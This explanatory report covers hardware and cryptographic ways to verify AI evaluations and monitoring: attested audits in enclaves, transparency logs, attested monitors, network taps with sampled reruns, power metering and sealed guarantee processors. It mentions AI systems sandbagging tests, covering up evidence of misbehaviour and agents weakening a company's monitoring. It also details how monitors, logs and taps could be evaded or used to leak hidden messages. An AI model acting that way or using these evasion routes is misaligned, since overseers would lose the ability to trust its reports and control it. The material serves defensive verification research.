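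In the last stage, inference, users put questions to the model. A third enclave downloads both records, and the developer uploads the full model. The enclave computes the model's hash and shuts down if it isn't 3a. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks the enclave's signature and measurements and follows the records from 3a to 9f to 51.4%. The enclave returns the answer with a final signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator exactly which model produced it.

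### Keeping the tested code away from the code that signs

The enclave contains programs from people who may want to cheat. The test program, or any code that the developer supplies with the model, could be written to change the recorded hash. Schnabl and colleagues therefore run the model and the test in a sandbox inside the enclave, separate from the code that computes hashes and requests signatures.

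However, the model and the test program share this sandbox, so any program code the developer supplies with the model might alter the score before it leaves the sandbox. The safer option, which Schnabl and colleagues also describe, is to put the code that runs the model into the published image, so that the developer uploads only weights.

The published pseudocode for the audit has two weaknesses that a real implementation should correct. It computes the hashes after the test has finished, so code that broke out of the sandbox could replace the model before then, and the enclave would record the wrong hash. The hardware also signs only the hashes of the model and the test, not the score, although the paper's text describes a signature covering all three. If the pseudocode were implemented literally, someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

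### What a public log adds

The enclaves publish their records in a transparency log, which is a public list. Anyone can see new entries, and nobody should be able to remove one unnoticed. Such logs usually arrange the hashes of their entries in a tree. The operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until there is a single value, the root. The root depends on every entry, so it changes if the operator changes or deletes an old one. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, from which the user recalculates the root.

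A dishonest operator could still show one root to the regulator and another to the public. This can be caught only if users or independent watchers compare the roots. The tree also contains no evidence of events that were never logged.

Embedded evaluators could benefit from a log even without enclaves. If OpenAI had published the hash of every checkpoint as training produced it, METR could ask for the 37th and confirm that the file it received matched the published hash. OpenAI could still leave a checkpoint out of the log from the start, but it couldn't omit or replace a logged one undetected after learning what METR was looking for.

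### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a service that lets customers set aside part of a rented machine as an enclave their own administrators can't enter. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model quantized to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers). They also ran the same prompts on two ordinary machines without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits.

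| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine with 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine with 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but this figure is $2.61 divided by $0.12, which compares an ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

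Very little of that gap comes from the enclave's protection. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because the host needs its own cores, so Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU.

The enclave probably didn't cause the lower accuracy either. The three set-ups without a GPU differ by up to four percentage points, about what chance would produce with 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference between these set-ups and the GPU to the lower precision and a shorter limit on the text the model could process.

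They expected a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and noted that these GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model. Both points are out of date, because Asad and Grunseid measured only small performance losses when eight Blackwell GPUs ran one large model. Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to reject attested evaluation for a model that fits on one server. It is probably higher for the largest models, which may need several servers.

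The prototype also ran only question-and-answer tests. An agent that writes code or browses files needs a sandbox to work in. If the sandbox is an ordinary virtual machine outside the enclave, whoever controls it can falsify the output of the agent's commands, and the enclave will sign a score based on that false output. The sandbox would need its own attestation, or the evaluator would have to run it.

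### What the signature covers

If the hardware and the published image are sound, a valid record proves which program tested which model and what score it produced. The developer can't swap in a better-behaved model for the test, and nobody can edit the score afterwards. Honest mistakes, such as mixing up two models' results, also become less likely. The record is strong evidence in a dispute over what happened during a test.

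An attested evaluation doesn't prove that the test was a good one. In the prototype's MMLU run, the model got 51.4% if answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes and 57.4% if they were left out. An enclave could have signed either score, and both would have been accurate. The toxicity score came from a second, smaller model that classified the answers, and the signature can't show whether this classifier recognises toxicity well. To judge the test, somebody has to read its program. When the auditor keeps the program secret, the public sees only a hash and has to rely on the regulator who approved the program.

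An attested record also doesn't show that the model performed as well as it could. Researchers have found that models can deliberately underperform on tests, and an enclave would accurately record the low score. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer hopes for a low score. A signature might make the problem worse if readers take it as a sign that the result is sound.

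Users may also talk to the full model while the enclave tested a quantized one. The record proves that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In a separate comparison of quantized versions, 12 out of 500 answers were toxic at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary models, but it wouldn't rule out a model that somebody had trained to behave well only at low precision.

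Finally, a hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the company uses it. An evaluator may have proof of how model 3a performed while the developer's own staff use model 3b. The inference stage solves this problem for users who connect through an attested enclave. It covers internal use, which OpenAI has asked Apollo Research and METR to examine, only if the developer runs its internal services the same way.

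### Repeating a test until the model passes

A log can be misleading even if every record in it is true. If an unsafe model has a 4% probability of passing a test by chance, a developer who runs the test 20 times has a 56% probability of getting at least one pass, and could publish only a passing record.

The design of Attestable Audits makes it difficult for a developer to rerun a secret test unnoticed. Each run needs a fresh enclave with a new key, and the auditor has to encrypt the test for that key. The developer therefore can't repeat the test without the auditor, who can count the runs. This safeguard disappears if the auditor's computer answers every request automatically and nobody checks how many runs took place.

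It also doesn't protect a public test. All three of the prototype's benchmarks are public, so a developer could test dozens of checkpoints on its own machines and submit only the best one to the enclave. Evaluators who want to prevent this should keep their questions secret, or at least write new ones for each audit.

The log could help reveal unfinished runs. In the published protocol, each enclave publishes a first record with its key before it receives the model. A first record without a matching score suggests that somebody stopped the run. The host controls the enclave's network connection, so it could hold back the first record, but the auditor can refuse to upload the test until that record appears in the log.

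### Trusting one vendor or several

A score from a Nitro Enclave is only as trustworthy as AWS, which makes the hardware, runs the cloud and signs the attestations. The enclave can protect an evaluator from a developer who rents machines from AWS, but it can't protect anyone from AWS itself. This matters for evaluations of Anthropic's models because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. A developer with its own data centre would have to use Intel's or AMD's protection instead, and could then attack the hardware physically, as in TEE.fail.

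Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. This makes the results harder to forge but the model and the test easier to steal. If each of three systems has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others, an attacker has a one in 8,000 chance of forging all three results. But each system holds a copy of the model and the test, so an attacker can steal them by breaking any one of the three, and the chance of that rises from 5% to 14%.

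The three scores will also rarely be identical. The prototype's MMLU results ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% on machines of the same type, partly because the model chooses its words with some randomness. Whoever compares the scores has to allow for such differences, so an attacker who has broken one system can change its score somewhat without being detected. Using several vendors is the obvious choice for an open model, whose weights don't need to be kept secret, but a developer with secret weights will probably insist on a single vendor.

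### Attested software in everyday use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, already uses attestation and a public log on a large scale. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their measurements in the log. A user's device sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running one of these images. Schnabl and colleagues compare their public images to this system.

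Apple's log serves privacy by identifying the programs that will handle the user's data, but it contains no scores from an outside auditor. Apple also makes the chips, the servers and the devices that do the checking, so users have little protection against a dishonest Apple beyond what independent researchers find in the published software images. The researchers' inspection still helps, because Apple would have to publish a malicious image before using it on customers whose devices work properly. AI developers could adopt the same rule for their model servers, so that an evaluator would at least know which software was in use on a given day.

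### Attesting that a monitor ran

METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour (METR). An attested monitor would be one way to do this. Some of its parts already exist, such as Airlock's protected supervisor and the attested inspection agent in 00SEVen.

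The evaluator needs to know that nothing could leave the model without passing through the monitor, not just that the monitor started. In OpenAI's October incident, the agents were still monitored but the programs they launched were not, so an attestation that the monitor was running would not have revealed the problem. The simplest way to route everything through the monitor is to put it and the model server in one attested image, where the monitor controls the only way out. Each answer could then carry a signed statement like the one in Attestable Audits, with the monitor's hash added.

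The monitor's records need protection as well. Each record can include a hash of the one before it, so that deleting the 60th of 100 breaks the chain, but deleting the last 20 goes undetected because the first 80 still form a valid chain. The monitor therefore has to send its latest hash and the number of records to an outside party regularly. If it does so every minute, an operator who cuts the power can hide at most the last minute of records, and the outside party will see that the reports have stopped.

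An attested monitor may still work poorly. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary. A signed copy of the system would have had the same vulnerabilities. Complete records can also be hard to analyse. Mother Jones reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often missed key details or were wrong.

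The hardest case is a machine that takes no part in attestation. A developer could run an attested, monitored copy of a model for the evaluator and a copy with neither safeguard in another building. Every signature from the first machine would be genuine. To find the second, an evaluator would need either a list of the developer's chips and a way to account for what each one was doing, or evidence that doesn't come from the developer's servers.

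## Can a separate device monitor an untrusted host?

An evaluator can measure a developer's servers from outside by attaching separate devices that record, for example, the data on the network cables or the electricity the servers use. This approach treats the whole host as suspect, from the model server down to the chip. The host's software can't edit the readings because it never handles them. The evaluator still has to trust the measuring device, but that device can be much simpler than a server, and the evaluator may be able to choose who makes it.

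Most research on such devices concerns treaties on AI, in which an inspector from one state would check a data centre whose operator answers to another state. The assumed adversary is stronger than the one most evaluators face, because a single government might control the data centre, the chip designer and the staff.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for such treaties. In a complete form, each could detect violations without help from the others.

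| Layer | What it rests on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own security | Limited versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Attached devices that record data passing between chips or servers | Engineers still have to develop suitable taps and a way to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Attached devices, plus trusted computers that repeat some of the work | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
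| Whistleblower programmes | People who report violations | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | People who fail to lie consistently | Simple and familiar, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | People and intercepted communications | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress, and they give no dates for that progress. Encouragingly, they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of these answers are untested.

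Attached devices should be much cheaper to replace than AI chips, whose own security features have failed in attacks such as TEE.fail. If a chip has a flaw that software can't fix, the owner has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The designers of a tap or meter can also put security ahead of speed.

The layers that rely on people also protect the devices, because anyone who tampers with a tap may need accomplices, any of whom could reveal it. AI projects can involve many people; OpenAI credited 287 for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. This protection may weaken as AI systems take over more of the work.

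### From a network cable to a rerun

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the answers leaving a data centre really came from the model that the operator declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for collecting the evidence. They leave the rerun to others, but the whole check would work like this:

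1. **Copy the traffic.** A tap on each cable between the data centre and the outside world captures the requests that enter and the answers that leave. It sits at a point where the traffic is unencrypted. If there is no such point, the operator has to keep the encryption keys and supply them later.
2. **Commit to it.** The device computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator stores the data itself, and can't alter it later without causing a mismatch with the hash.
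3. **Sample it.** The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. The operator can't prepare for this by being honest only about the chosen batches, because the inspector chooses after the hashes are fixed.
4. **Rerun the samples.** Trusted machines load the declared model and process the same requests again.
5. **Compare the answers.** A mismatch may mean that a different model produced the original answer, that somebody changed it, or that the rerun did not reproduce the original conditions.

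The operator won't want to give the inspector its model's weights for the rerun, so Baker and colleagues suggest doing the rerun on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspector supplies and runs the machines, while the operator controls what leaves the room.

The operator also has to worry that the tap will send the inspector more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address this with a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre between two outputs, so the operator receives a copy of everything that goes to the inspector. The operator can then recompute the hashes to check that nothing else was sent. The tap also releases the hashes on a schedule so that their timing can't carry a hidden message.

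Some fields in network packets have to be unpredictable, so an operator could hide messages in them. The device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help to choose. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. The result is random if either side chose at random, so neither has to trust the other's number generator.

### How many samples are enough?

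Suppose that somebody falsified a fraction f of the outputs. A randomly chosen output is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen outputs are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one falsified output is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the outputs are false, 300 samples will include at least one false output with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This probability hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so rerunning 300 is enough whether the data centre produced a million or a billion. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the inspector needs 3,200 samples to have a 96% chance of detecting falsification of 0.1% of the outputs.

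Sampling is unlikely to catch rare cheating. Baker and colleagues discuss an operator who joins the records of two training runs and presents them as one. If the record has 10,000 segments and only the join is false, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A better defence is to check every segment with a test that needs little computation, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

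The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false output. If only half of the false outputs differ noticeably from the genuine ones, the detectable fraction falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detection with 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%.

An evaluator with a trusted machine that can run the model can run a whole 500-question test on it, so it doesn't need a tap for that. Taps are more useful for activity that nobody could repeat in full, such as months of internal use. They could help show whether a company's staff were using the model the evaluator had tested.

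### Why honest reruns can differ

A rerun may not match the original even if nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

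A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the hardware, the software or the number of requests it handles together changes, and this can slightly change the sum. That small difference can determine which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. Later words depend on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

If 1% of honest answers failed to match, 300 samples would produce at least one mismatch 95% of the time, the same rate as if 1% of answers were false. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator can hide information within that tolerance.

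In a 2025 experiment on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information an attacker could hide despite this check. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the experiment used reruns with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, an attacker could hide about 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum without the check.

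However, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a large data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could still leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the GPUs run at full capacity and the attacker controls all the outputs, but it is by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

The best remedy is to make the computation repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that many fast systems already produce bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a large production model repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would also have to record which requests the GPU handled together, the software versions and the random seeds.

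An exact rerun normally needs the same type of chip, which may come from a supplier the inspector distrusts. Trusted hardware could imitate the chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computation.

### What never crosses the network

A tap at the edge of a data centre can't record computation that stays inside. The operator could train a secret model there, and the tap would capture nothing unless the operator sent out the results. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to stop the results from leaving, not to prevent the computation.

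Some results are also small enough to send out undetected. For example, an operator could pretend that a server had failed partway through an answer and encode a message in the stopping point. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine failures a day. An operator who used that many interruptions could send about 1,000 bits a day without raising the failure rate. That is enough to send a short sentence but far too little to steal a model.

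An evaluator monitoring an AI agent has a similar problem. A tap at the edge of the data centre may capture nothing unusual if the agent changes files on a server inside, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring.

Taps inside the data centre could capture more, including activations that pass between servers. But Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap there would receive about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample or process the data immediately. Links between chips in the same server are about ten times faster and often use proprietary technology, so tapping them would require redesigning some hardware. If a model fits on one server, its activations may never reach a tap outside that server.

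Captured traffic still has to be interpreted. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a way to measure the amount of traffic inside a server would take less than a year to develop. But it says these measurements probably wouldn't distinguish training from ordinary use, because both split work between chips in similar ways.

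### Sending logs through a one-way link

A fibre link can be physically one-way if it has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other, and nothing that can send light back. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters and isolators so the operator can observe the link to the inspector without interfering with it. An evaluator could use a similar link to protect ordinary evaluation logs.

The harness would write each record and immediately send it to a separate log store. If a model took over the harness after the 59th record, it could send false records from the 60th onwards but could not change the first 59. The log store would also timestamp each record on arrival, using its own clock, so the model could not backdate a false one.

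The log store can't request a missing record because its link from the harness is one-way. The harness should therefore number its records and send each one more than once. A missing number would then suggest interference or a fault. Like an attested monitor, the harness should also report at regular intervals, so that a missed report serves as a warning.

Sending only hashes would need little storage, since the 32-byte hashes of a million records take up 32 megabytes. But a hash can only prove that a record has changed. To recover the original, the evaluator needs a copy of the full record in the log store.

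If an attacker controls the harness before the test begins, it can send false records over the one-way link, and the log store will keep them. The log store also needs its own administrator and password, or somebody who breaks into the server may be able to log in to the store by another route.

### Measuring power

Power meters can detect computation that sends no data over a network. A chip uses electricity while it works, and its owner would have to tamper with the wiring or the meter to hide this. The inspector can measure how long the chips were active and check whether the declared work explains that time.

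As a made-up example, suppose a power meter shows that 1,000 chips were active for 24 hours, or 24,000 chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and efficient software achieves 40% of this. The operator declares work that required 3 × 10^22 operations. The declared work explains:

3 × 10^22 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 20,800 chip-hours

This leaves about 3,200 chip-hours, or 13% of the total, unexplained. But if efficient software could use 50% of the chips' capacity, the declared work would explain only about 16,700 chip-hours, leaving 31% unexplained. The inspector may not know which figure for capacity use is right. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

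Inspectors could also look at how power use changes over time, since different programs produce different patterns. An operator might then design a secret program with the same pattern as the declared one, or pad the declared program with unnecessary calculations. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these methods to suit rules that can tolerate some undeclared computation.

Power measurements would be more useful for finding an undeclared training run than for checking one evaluation. A model uses about the same power whether its answer is harmless or dangerous.

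### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that sits much closer to the chip. The design, called flexHEG, seals one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Data and instructions can reach the AI chips only through the guarantee processor, so it can check them.

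The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the model's design. It could also block the chip from running certain work. Its rules would be open to inspection, and an update would need approval from whichever parties had agreed to share control, from the chip's owner to a group of states.

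The enclosure protects both processors from attackers with physical access to the machine, who can defeat today's encrypted memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe walls with an embedded mesh of fine conductors. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the enclosure then erases its secret keys. A battery keeps the sensors working if somebody disconnects the power.

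The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently, for example with a burst of high voltage from charged capacitors. Guillotine's most extreme measures have a similar purpose, but they destroy whole machines on human orders. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the inspector only wants to know about a chip's past use, an enclosure that shows damage may be enough.

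A sealed enclosure is hard to cool and repair. NVIDIA's B200 chip produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an enclosure with 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days, although some failures might need only a restart. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep working after a failure.

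They wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very optimistic. They estimated that if the guarantee processor had to be part of the AI chip's design, such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Replacing the network card in existing servers would be faster.

A card in an ordinary expansion slot would be even easier to install and might be able to read the GPU's memory directly, including activations. But the data would pass through other components before reaching the card, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could falsify it. A separate device inside an untrusted host can therefore have the same weakness as NVIDIA's Argus, which depends on the host for access to the memory it inspects.

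### What has been built

| Component | Current state |
|---|---|
| Gateway that hashes a data centre's traffic | A design and a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second |
| Devices that clean hidden messages from packet headers | Working hardware at 100 gigabits per second |
| Reruns that allow for rounding differences | Experiments on open models |
| Power monitor for a guarantee processor | A prototype |
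| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small security devices, but not for AI chips |
| Complete guarantee processor and enclosure for AI chips | A proposal |

The gateway's components are therefore further developed than the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The simulation, written in ordinary Python, ran at less than a thousandth of the speed of a typical 100-gigabit link, but specialised hardware should be much faster.

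The enclosures on sale are better evidence that tamper protection can work. In 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under a US government security standard, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. Petrie and Aarne still thought a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. An enclosure for AI chips would be harder to protect because it would have to be larger and release much more heat.

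### When two readings share a cause

Suppose a tool and an outside device each give a wrong reading 6% of the time, about the figure in the six-layer example. Both are wrong at once 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06) if their errors are independent, but 6% of the time if every error has a shared cause.

Most real cases will fall between these figures. Suppose each reading is still wrong 6% of the time, but a shared cause makes both wrong 2% of the time. If the remaining errors are independent, both readings are wrong about 2.2% of the time. That is six times the rate under full independence, even though only a third of each reading's errors have a shared cause.

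With a second device, the two readings will also sometimes disagree. If their errors are independent, exactly one reading is wrong in about 11% of cases. The evaluator then knows there is a problem but not which reading to believe, and needs a third source of evidence or an inspection.

A shared supplier could cause simultaneous errors. NVIDIA makes both GPUs and network cards, so a flaw in its design process or a stolen signing key might affect a server and the card that monitors it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's result. If each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is about 0.03%. But the three manufacturers might use the same factory or copy the same open-source design, which could make the real figure much higher.

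In Cankaya and colleagues' approach, each side relies on its own components and uses the optical splitters to check the other's, so the two sides don't need to find a processor they both trust. This is sensible because, according to a 2026 survey the paper cites, no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

A tap can lose this independence if the operator's staff install it, because they could leave one cable untapped or connect the tap to a harmless cluster. The inspector therefore needs to check the building for other cables and radio transmitters, and return at random times to look for tampering. This would be a large task if every AI chip needed its own device, since NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024.

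The device also has its own trusted computing base, including its chips, firmware, clock, signing keys and supply chain. A tap that only copies and hashes data can be very simple, because it doesn't have to interpret what an attacker has written. But the gateway in Cankaya and colleagues' design rewrites packet headers and tracks every connection, so a bug could interrupt the data centre's traffic or leave a channel open. A guarantee processor that can block work is riskier still, because an attacker who controls it could shut down the chips it supervises.

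If governments stopped trusting the monitoring devices, the alternatives would have serious drawbacks. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that states could give one another full visibility of the work on their AI chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power, but they would then lose the chips' economic benefits.
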